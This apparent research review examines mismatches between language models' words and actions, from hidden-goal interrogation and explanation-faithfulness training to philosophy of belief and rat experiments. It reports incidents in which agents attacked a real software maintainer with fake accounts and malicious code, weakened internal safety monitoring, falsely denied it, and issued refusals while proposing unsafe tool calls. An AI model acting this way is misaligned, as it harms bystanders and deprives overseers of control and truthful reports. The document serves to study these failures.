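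The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden goal in the system prompt and an instruction to keep it secret. In one task, the model books travel for a group and must use only American Airlines, although its flights are far more expensive. In another, it must share the user's location with an outside address indefinitely. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal, while the retrained model almost always admitted it. When the retrained model had no hidden goal, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time, so it hadn't simply learned to say yes.

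The training changed what the model reported but had no significant effect on how often it achieved its hidden goals or evaded a monitor. The model's admissions also reflected its instructions more than its actions. It achieved its hidden goals in 45 to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but admitted having such a goal whether or not it had succeeded. These tasks don't show whether an agent would confess to a goal it acquired during training, when its prompt contains no such instruction to repeat.

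The interrogation worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question, recovering between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden goal, depending on the task. Beginning with an open question about a secret objective led to more denials.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, study behaviour that comes from training, such as giving false answers under a narrow condition. They attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that makes a fine-tuned model describe its hidden behaviour in plain language. The method detected all seven behaviours they had planted. In some cases the model had become more widely harmful than its training data would suggest, which is evidence that the descriptions draw on the model as well as the data. Since a developer can remove the adapter after questioning, this approach needn't cause the drift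 that Blandfort and Pawar found.

### Explanations that name their causes

Training a model to explain its choices is harder, because there are no known correct explanations to train on. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) bases a reward on a narrower test of whether an explanation mentions a change that altered the answer.

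In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then add the word "secretly". If the model now answers that Jordan wants to take credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions the added word when it changed the answer, or leaves it out when it did not, and 0 otherwise.

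Before using this reward, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when the same models explained their decisions, they still struggled to mention the words they could identify as influential, so training them to answer the yes-or-no question accurately didn't make their explanations accurate.

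Reinforcement learning with the reward improved the explanations. The correlation between a word's influence and its mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a set of questions not used in training. The improvement transferred only weakly to a different kind of change. After training on random words, Llama became somewhat better at mentioning hints about the user's opinion, but training on the hints didn't help with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

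A model could also earn this reward by changing its decisions. It would get the full reward if added words never affected its answer and it never mentioned them, which might be an improvement. It would also get the full reward if added words always changed its answer and it always mentioned them, but that would make it easier to sway. Neither strategy would score well on the correlation that Cheah and colleagues use for their final test, because a correlation requires some words that change the answer and some that don't.

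*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* trains models to prefer explanations that depend on the same parts of the input as their answers do. The training signal comes from attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. After training, explanations and answers depended on more similar parts of the input, with no loss of task accuracy. However, an explanation can depend on the right words and still describe their role incorrectly.

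### Training words or deeds alone

If a model's statements and actions came from a common belief, training one should change the other. Xu and colleagues tested this on questions from their Words and Deeds Consistency Test that have no correct answer. They trained models to reverse their abstract answers and checked whether their choices in concrete situations also changed. They also trained models to reverse their concrete choices and checked their abstract answers.

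Training a model's statements or its actions changed the trained side far more often than the untrained side, and a substantial share of the changes on the untrained side moved it away from agreement. Suppose a model says that children should learn to co-operate but, as a camp counsellor, organises a competitive obstacle course. Training it to say that children should compete would make its statements match its choice, but if it then switched to a team exercise, the two would disagree again.

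Xu and colleagues take these results as support for their hypothesis that the knowledge behind a model's words and the knowledge behind its actions don't share a unified space. They suspect that developers' usual training adjusts the two separately. But some of their results suggest a partial connection, because beliefs that a model adopted early in each phase of training were more likely to carry over to whichever side, words or actions, was not being trained.

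Each lesson also taught little more than the opposite answer to a multiple-choice question. In the experiments with planted facts, too, models made little use of a fact they had learned only from paraphrases of one description. The failure to carry over may therefore be due more to this kind of training than to how models store beliefs.

Xu and colleagues found that more varied training helped bring a model's statements and actions into agreement. They compared training on each question repeated four times, on four paraphrases of it, and on four sets of new matching examples written by another language model. They measured the share of question pairs on which the model's statements and actions agreed.

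| Model | Before | Repeated questions | Paraphrases | New matching examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 66% | 71% | 74% | 86% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 54% | 62% | 64% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 49% | 53% | 55% | 63% |

The new examples helped most, but the model may have learned from them what to say and what to do without connecting the two. Xu and colleagues believe that a full solution requires changes to the models' architecture. Researchers could test that claim with a harder test, in which they train a model on a belief and then look for the belief's effects in tasks unlike any of the examples, as Slocum and colleagues did with the bakery's repair budget.

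## Agents with tools whose actions contradict what they say

Most of the actions described so far could do no harm. Models bet imaginary money, moved a marker around a map or diagnosed patients on paper, and researchers could repeat each test hundreds of times. Agents with working tools edit real files and write to real people, so the consequences can be serious when they say one thing and do another. Such a contradiction is also harder to interpret, because it may have happened only once, after many hours of activity.

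Outsiders see only the cases that someone found and decided to publish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how much finding them can depend on chance. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. A scan of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four and nothing else as serious. But that scan first looked for signs of internet access, so it would probably miss an agent that misdescribed its work on an offline machine.

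### An attack on a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

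UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst of these cases. The model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions had mistakenly prohibited the intended approach, so the model could hardly have succeeded within the rules.

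XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer objected to the code, the model called the problem an honest mistake and then tried to add the malicious code again. This deception resembles GPT-5.2 announcing the cheap dish while planning to order the expensive one. An attacker has an obvious reason to lie, so the lie is weak evidence of what the model believed.

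The model's private reasoning matches its actions much better. In it, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", meaning characters invented for the exercise. If the model really believed this, it was mistaken but consistent. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that in August AISI wasn't yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

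### Replaying the agent's notes

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this for AISI by restarting the model partway through the attack. When an agent's history grows too long, the model replaces it with a summary and continues from that. The summary in the original run described real people as "personas", so the model's earlier guess appeared in its own notes as fact. The researchers first made this wording neutral, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainers were outside the exercise and that the attack would affect real people.

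The researchers started the model from each version of the summary, then either let it continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's tool calls. They ran the continuation 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it continued in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. "Continuing" includes preparing for an attack as well as attempting one. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack and to undo what it had done, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

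### Which explanation fits

The first section gives four explanations: the model doesn't know, wants something else, fails to act on what it knows, or misreports. The first explanation fits the original run reasonably well but the replay badly, because the model could give the right answer when asked.

A model that cared more about winning than about a stranger's safety could truthfully say that the attack would harm someone and still continue. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing the task. But in one clarification they stated that the attack wouldn't lead to the protected data, so a model that accepted this and wanted only to win would have had no reason to continue.

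The summary also kept a ranked list of next steps, most of which continued the attack. Mythos 5 may have followed its old plan without checking it against the clarifications, whereas a question about harm led it directly to them. That would be a failure to act on what it knew, similar to that of the map-game agent, whose next move depended heavily on the reasoning text in front of it. In many of the attacking runs, the models never considered harm. Explicit reasoning about it appeared in 11 to 57% of those runs, depending on the model.

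Some of the gap between what the models say and what they do may come from the wording of the question. When asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison said yes and often attacked anyway. Only three (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) showed a clear gap when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. Mentioning harm encourages a cautious answer, which may not reflect what the model assumes while it works.

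The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of its attack. The further it got, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, even though the summary contained all 16 clarifications. Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, found that what the model had seen since the restart was evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. So the model's answers moved closer to its actions and further from the evidence.

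Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They list 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, found in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant was a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human developers keep such a file. Another was that the maintainer couldn't be a bystander because no legitimate exercise would allow an attack on one.

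Errors caused only by ignorance should go in both directions, so the one-sidedness suggests another cause. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person, and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easy to miss. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

Agreement between an agent's reasoning and its actions is less reassuring when the reasoning is motivated. In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model presented its actions as acceptable in its reasoning.

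### Before and after the attack begins

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's replays of one run with different edits. When replays started from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them. That figure fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. When replays started from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself in 2% of them, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that this reflects a kind of "momentum".

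The two investigations conflict less than they seem to, because AISI restarted the model after it had already approached the project. Information about harm seems to affect whether Mythos 5 starts such an attack far more than whether it stops. The successful edit was also a different kind of change, because Anthropic put the warning into the model's own reasoning, so the model may have been following its own text rather than acting on a belief about the developers.

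These replays provide much more evidence than a single incident can. But they are all variations on one history, and the simulated tool results may differ from what the real internet would have returned.

### Other models and the suspicion of a test

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the incident was a one-off by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recording whether the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

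| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
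| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked difficult. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its history in 153 of 200 runs.

The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to their good behaviour, while AISI can't rule out that they were careful because they thought someone was checking. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs while it worked, but when asked afterwards, it identified the test as one of its conduct 45% of the time. As with harm, it could work this out when asked but seldom considered it unprompted.

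In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, which was true. Attacking a target that the model correctly believes is imaginary doesn't contradict its stated belief, though it still breaks the rules of the exercise, so the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays. They still recommend treating such behaviour as evidence of a fault, because models also say they are in a simulation when they aren't. OpenAI has reported signs of this suspicion in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

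### A refusal and a tool call

An agent can contradict itself within a single output, because the output can contain both text for the user and a tool call, and nothing forces the two to agree. In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found that agents built on several leading models wrote refusals in line with policy and still proposed the unsafe action through a tool. Anyone who audited only the conversation would have recorded a refusal. Preventing the calls from running didn't always stop the agents from proposing them, so an agent may appear safe only because other software blocks its unsafe calls.

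When an agent's refusal identifies an action as unsafe and the agent takes it anyway, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Training might have taught the model to write refusals without changing its tool use to match, as Xu and colleagues suspect happens with words and deeds in general. Yu and colleagues call the pattern "cognitive–action decoupling", a term that implies the refusal is the agent's real thinking. But the tool call might be a better guide to what the model is inclined to do, just as the hotel clerks' conduct was at least as informative as their employers' letters to LaPiere.

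Determining whether an agent's actions contradict what it says requires its text and tool calls in order, with the exact inputs to each call. An agent contradicts itself if it declines to delete a customer's account and then sends the deletion command, but not if it declines and then looks up the account.

### Agents that weakened their monitoring

OpenAI has published a series of reports on its own agents' misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues count three notices and nine reports up to September 2026. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) describes disclosures that month of models fabricating information and hiding from testers. In October, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026), OpenAI added two cases in which agents carrying out tasks took routine instructions as permission to weaken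 the company's internal safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), both cases arose in internal coding work, and OpenAI didn't rank them among its most severe. OpenAI said the behaviour could be benign over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

An agent that sincerely read its instructions as permission acted on a mistaken belief about them. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar readings in simulated exercises, where models took a general message to continue the task as authority to attack. A developer could show the model the same instruction in a fresh session and ask whether the instruction allows anyone to weaken the monitoring. If the model says no, it adopts the permissive reading only when that reading is useful.

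The denial looks like misreporting, but that depends on what the agent could see when it answered. If it had summarised its history and left out the change to the monitoring, it may have had no record of the change. If the record was still in its context, the denial could have any of the causes already discussed for false denials, including concealment and habit. OpenAI could restart the agent from just before the question, ask it many times and compare its answers with those of a copy that had left the monitoring alone. This would be much like the test with and without the user's city in the prompt.

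Without such a comparison, a single denial shows that the agent can give a false account of its work, which matters to anyone relying on that account, but it is weak evidence that the agent believed the opposite of what it said.

### Overstated research reports

An agent could also misdescribe work that nobody has forbidden. For example, an agent tasked with inventing a better way of training models might run its own experiments and then write a report claiming a larger gain than its method gives.

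An overstatement like this may not contradict anything the agent believed. Suppose the agent tries 20 changes to the usual method, none of which helps, and chance typically shifts each measured score by one point. The best of the 20 will look nearly two points better than no change. An agent that reports this figure without allowing for the number of attempts is making a mistake that human researchers make too. It would be misreporting if it reran the best change, saw the gain disappear and still reported the first figure.

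Others can check an agent's research claims against a record, which they can't do with claims about what it thought. The logs show which experiments the agent ran and what it saw before it wrote its report, and new runs show whether the gain it reported was real. A developer could also give the logs to the same model in a fresh session and ask how large the gain was. If the model gave a much smaller figure than the report did, the agent had the information it needed for an accurate report and didn't use it.

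## Whether agreement between words and actions supports crediting agents with beliefs

If a research agent's logs show that its best result disappeared in a rerun, the agent had that information, but it may not have believed it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational*, point out that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, although the snow knows nothing about animals. In the everyday sense, believing something involves a tendency to act as if it were true, which the snow lacks.

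That idea leaves open what to conclude when a model's words and actions conflict, and whether their agreement is enough to credit the model with a belief. Two conflicts from earlier experiments are useful test cases. One model, trained on false documents, used an inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but called that law false when researchers had it criticise a text. In a bandit game, Gemma wrote that untried buttons had infinite scores, then pressed one it had already tried.

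### Believing in part

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that to believe something is to fit a certain profile, made up of what a believer would typically say, do, infer and feel. No single item is essential, and a person can fit the profile in part. In one of his examples, a professor argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, yet is surprised when a black student says something insightful. Schwitzgebel holds that there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes what she argues. He places her in between, and thinks the best description lists the situations in which she resembles a believer and those in which she doesn't.

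This suits the gravity model well. A developer also learns more from such a list than from a verdict, because the list helps predict which law the model will use for a new request. Gemma's only resemblance to someone who believes that untried buttons score highest is that it wrote a sentence saying so. If a person did the same turn after turn, we would probably say she had copied out the rule without taking it in.

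If the feelings in Schwitzgebel's profile are essential to belief, a model without feelings can never fully fit the profile, however it acts. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) questions whether an account of belief needs to include tendencies to have conscious experiences.

Other philosophers think that people's beliefs are divided into fragments, and that people use different fragments in different situations. David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs in different circumstances. The gravity model may likewise use one store of knowledge for physics problems and another for criticism. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes the related point that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes. A model that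 contradicts something it said in another context may therefore have been honest both times.

One can explain any inconsistency by supposing another fragment. To avoid this, a researcher would have to predict which requests draw on which fragment, for example that the gravity model will use the false law to plan a satellite's orbit and the true one to referee a paper. Fragmentation does not explain the bandit gap well, because Gemma wrote the rule and broke it within a few lines of the same response, so it would have had to switch fragments in the middle of an answer.

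### Habits and associations

The philosopher Tamar Gendler describes visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon who believe it is safe but tremble anyway. She calls the state behind the trembling an alief, an automatic response that comes from association and can persist when a person knows better. On her account, the trembling doesn't count against the belief.

Walkways like this also come up in work on Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) discuss an exception in *Assertion and Belief*. A visitor who has seen the inspection results, but notices that she still expects the glass to give way, might reasonably say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Gendler would credit her with the belief that it is safe,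 while Zheng and colleagues do not. So her behaviour alone doesn't settle whether she has that belief.

Habits can also override knowledge. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes rats that knew a maze so well that they ran into the end wall after experimenters shortened one of its alleys. People who have just rearranged a room still head for the corner where the easy chair used to be, even though they remember moving it.

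Some agents show something similar. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent on a grid always fetched the key when a locked door blocked its way, but useless keys also influenced its behaviour. One test map had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, to see whether the agent would favour that route. The paper conjectures that the agent had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The route with the key is no longer than the other, so this isn't much of a conflict, but it is the kind of pull that Gendler has in mind.

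A similar attraction to buttons that have already given a reward might explain Gemma's choices. But an alief is supposed to be automatic and a belief reflective, and that distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because one process produces all of its output. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that one could reasonably call all of a model's behaviour reflexive, or all of it learned. Gemma also had room to reflect and had just written out the rule. The gravity case fits the alief explanation even less well, since solving a problem and criticising a text both look like deliberate work.

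### Predictions and characters

According to Daniel Dennett, a system believes whatever we must suppose it believes to predict its behaviour well, assuming it is broadly rational. On this view, a system's reports of its beliefs have no special authority, because they are just more behaviour to predict. We can predict most of Gemma's presses by supposing it thinks the button that has done best is the best one, but very few from its remark about infinite scores. No single belief about gravity predicts both the other model's physics and its criticism.

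This approach can seem too generous. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that has no way of getting any cheese. Since nothing it does makes a difference, wandering at random counts as pursuing the cheese as well as possible. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, similarly object that psychologists who explain animals' behaviour by beliefs and desires could explain sunflowers turning towards the light in the same way. They want researchers to specify when such explanations fail.

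Dennett argues that crediting something with beliefs is justified only if doing so predicts more than a simpler description would. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing, because we already knew that it wouldn't move. By that standard, Gemma's play gives little reason to credit it with beliefs, since the description "it repeats what has worked" predicts its presses just as well.

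Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, or as maintaining many possible characters at once. In his example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user has it redo its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits everything it has said. On this view, the gravity model plays a physics student and then a critic, each of them consistent, and a conflict between words and actions is a flaw in the performance that doesn't reveal what the model believes. The bandit gap is awkward for this view, though, because a single character, told to calculate carefully, contradicts itself.

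Experiments with planted facts count somewhat against the role-play view. When Slocum and colleagues put false claims in a model's prompt, the model often dropped them under challenge, as an actor might drop a part. Models trained on documents containing false claims mostly kept them. Shanahan could reply that a chatbot's ordinary helpful manner is a character too. But if a planted fact persisted across many characters, including some with no reason to believe it, it would be natural to attribute the belief to the model itself.

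### Whether a model could have beliefs at all

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject the common sceptical argument that a language model can't really know anything because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching the goal. Evolution favoured ancestors who reproduced, whether or not their beliefs were true, and people still came to track the truth in many areas because it was useful. Similarly, a model might track the truth because that helps it predict text.

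Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model may represent the world, but question whether any of its representations are beliefs. A belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas someone who only imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake. A model trained only to continue text has done its job if it predicts well, even if it relies on a false but simpler picture of the world. Its states are therefore not defective just because they are false, so none of them is a belief, even if the model's words and actions always agree.

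On this account, models can gain beliefs through further training in which people reward truthful answers. So an inconsistent chatbot might be irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, whereas an inconsistent base model would be neither rational nor irrational, like a toaster.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same training more critically, as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If they are right, the training's standard may be approval rather than truth. Planted facts are another problem for Hofweber and colleagues' account. Slocum and colleagues got a model to adopt the idea that cakes bake at 450°F by training it to predict false documents, so whatever state holds the idea fulfilled its function by being false. Hofweber and colleagues would seemingly have to deny that this state is a belief, although the model used the idea when writing oven code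 and advising on safety.

At the other extreme, *AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents have beliefs under a wide range of accounts of belief, except those that define belief by the scientific details of human thinking. In the agents it considers, sentences in ordinary language play the role of beliefs, so that "their language of thought is English". But the argument relies partly on people having designed those sentences to work as beliefs do, and in the bandit gap, a sentence failed to work that way. On this approach, then, a mismatch does count against belief, at least for the sentence the agent ignored.

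A mismatch between what an agent says and what it does is the strongest evidence against belief when both occur in one situation, with the same information throughout and a goal set by someone else. The bandit game meets these conditions. The gravity experiment provides weaker evidence because it varied the request, and most of these accounts allow a believer to respond differently to different requests.

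### How psychologists credit rats with beliefs

Animals don't report their beliefs, so anyone who credits them with beliefs has only their actions to go on, and successful actions alone aren't enough to show that they have beliefs. Blaisdell describes the cats that Edward Thorndike put in "puzzle boxes" in the 1890s. A cat could get out by, for example, pressing a lever, and with practice it got out faster. Thorndike concluded that the cats didn't understand how their actions led to escape, and that success had merely strengthened the habit of doing a certain thing in a certain box.

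The umbrella problem applies to animals too. *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks. In an experiment that Blaisdell reviews, rats wandered through a maze for ten trials without finding food, taking many wrong turns. On the eleventh trial they found some, and on the twelfth they made about as few errors as rats that had found food every time. They had already learned the maze but had no reason to avoid wrong turns until they found food there.

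One solution is to change an animal's information and its wants separately. Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an action should be explained by belief and desire only if experiments show that it depends on both a belief about what the action causes and a desire for the result. The usual test, as *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes it, is whether the animal adjusts its behavior when the link between act and outcome changes (belief) and when the value of the outcome changes (desire).

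*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes a test by Balleine and Dickinson of whether rats act on beliefs about what their actions produce. The rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sucrose and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then gave away one of the rewards, so that a rat was as likely to get it by doing nothing as by performing the action that had earned it.

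*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* gives exact numbers for a schedule of this kind, in which two levers earned two flavours of pellet. In each second, the first press had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. In each second without a press, a free pellet arrived with the same probability. Over a 20-minute session, a rat that pressed the lever for that flavour every second could expect 1,200 × 0.05 = 60 pellets, and so could a rat that never touched it. The strength of the link,

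Δ*P* = *P*(pellet | press) − *P*(pellet | no press),

fell from 0.05 − 0 to 0.05 − 0.05, which is zero. Pressing the other lever was still the only way to get the other flavour.

An animal acting purely from habit should keep pressing even when pellets also arrive without a press, because a pellet still follows a press as often as before. Balleine and Dickinson's rats did less of the action whose reward they could now get without acting. The drop was selective, so a full stomach or general distraction can't explain it. In some later experiments both actions declined, but the one whose reward also came without it declined significantly more.

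To test the desire half, the experimenters let rats eat as much as they wanted of one of the foods, then offered them both actions without giving any reward. The rats preferred the action that used to earn the other food. If the actions had still been rewarded, the rats could have tasted the food, found they no longer wanted it, and adjusted by trial and error.

Some purposeful-looking behaviour fails these tests. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecks at a light because the light has signalled food. The experimenters then cancel the food whenever the pigeon pecks. Eventually the bird stops pecking, food follows the light again, and this food makes it start pecking again. The critics Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that animals in such experiments may still believe that approaching gets them food, since some food keeps arriving. But an animal acting on that belief would have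 no reason to start pecking because of food that came when it didn't peck.

An animal can also lose its sensitivity through overtraining. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, moderately trained rats adjust with little difficulty to changes in the reward or in the link between action and reward, while overtrained rats and people don't. An animal may also fail to adjust because of how the experiment was run. Heyes and Dickinson note that making rats thirsty changes how hard they work for sucrose solution only if they have already consumed it while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats weren't acting on a desire.

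### Model experiments with the same form

The replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project are the closest match to the test with free pellets, though they weren't designed as one. Järviniemi and colleagues cut the link between action and reward by telling the model that the attack wouldn't get it the protected data, and the model continued anyway. By the standard used for animals, this counts against the explanation that the model continued because it believed it would get the data.

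Information about harm was also much more effective at preventing the attack than at stopping it once it had started. This resembles the difference between moderately trained and overtrained rats, although a rat's habit forms over many sessions and the agent's would have had to form within a single run.

Experiments that change the value of outcomes have had mixed results. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* did not adjust to rising penalties for wrong answers, while GPT-5.6 Terra adjusted its bets to the payoffs almost correctly.

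Planting a fact also manipulates a belief while keeping the goal the same. The model that learned to bake at 450°F presumably still aims to write a working recipe, but it changes the temperature. A mere association between cakes and 450 would produce the same change. Slocum and colleagues also ask questions only remotely related to the planted fact, such as one about a bakery's repair budget, and the answers to these are harder to explain by association alone.

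Rats and models usually learn about the change in different ways. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, distinguish changing a machine by description, where the input names or shows the intended state, from changing it by consequences, where the state follows from the results of its own actions. The rat finds out about the free pellets by getting them, whereas a model typically reads a sentence about the payoffs. The model's training text also contains many accounts of how people respond to payoffs.

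### Four criteria for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models. They propose looking for a representation of truth inside the network, which researchers can inspect in full. They give four criteria for counting such a representation as belief-like, each a matter of degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from models |
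| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The reading is mostly right where the model ought to know | In the map game, probes always read the key correctly but found the exact position only 34.8% of the time |
| Coherence | The reading respects logic and probability, and survives rewording | Reported probabilities often break these rules, though a report isn't an internal reading |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | A truth probe caught most planted falsehoods but missed all those about recent events |
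| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Steering a decoded belief moved play the right way in about 70% of trials in a simple game, where chance was 50% |

Accuracy comes first for the same reason that an interpreter of an unknown language starts with remarks about chairs and rain, where the speaker is probably right. Accuracy isn't enough on its own, because true statements of settled facts tend to share many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of published probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% on sentences containing "not", even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

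Coherence matters because we couldn't say what a model believes if it accepted that seven is larger than two but rejected that two is smaller than seven. Coherence alone is not enough, though, because a model that tracked what most Westerners believe would be nearly as coherent as one that tracked what is true. There is also weak evidence against uniformity, the requirement that a model represent truth in the same way across subjects. One team found that the direction in the activations that marks truth seemed to differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. If models track truth in this piecemeal way, the fragmentation view would be a natural description of them.

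Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a way to check the criterion of use, which is whether a model relies on a belief when it acts. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for rain over a newspaper or an apple. The researcher then pushes its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that belief. Yamin and colleagues say their comparison of reported probabilities with diagnoses puts this criterion into practice. However, their comparison applies the criterion to a report, and a test of outputs can refute a report but can't confirm it.

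The entries in the table come from different models and different probes, so they don't show that any one representation meets all four criteria. The evidence varies most on the use criterion. In the map game, steering along a probe's direction produced the intended move no more often than a random perturbation did.

### Other ways to get agreement

Agreement between a model's words and actions could come from its training text, which contains many people who say that it will rain and then take an umbrella. A model that continues such text will match its actions to its words without having any state that resembles a belief. Schulz and Scheuber make the same argument about claims that chatbots have psychiatric conditions. GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading a story about a trauma, and as less anxious after a relaxation exercise. But its training text describes how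 people answer such questionnaires after a trauma. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out this explanation.

One proposed test for states that come from text in the prompt has independent models read that text and forecast the result, once for a person who has read it and once for a model. If the forecast is right, the result can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of the text. The test would suit experiments in which a model answers a questionnaire and then acts in the same conversation. If another model could predict the actions from the answers, the agreement between them would need no further explanation.

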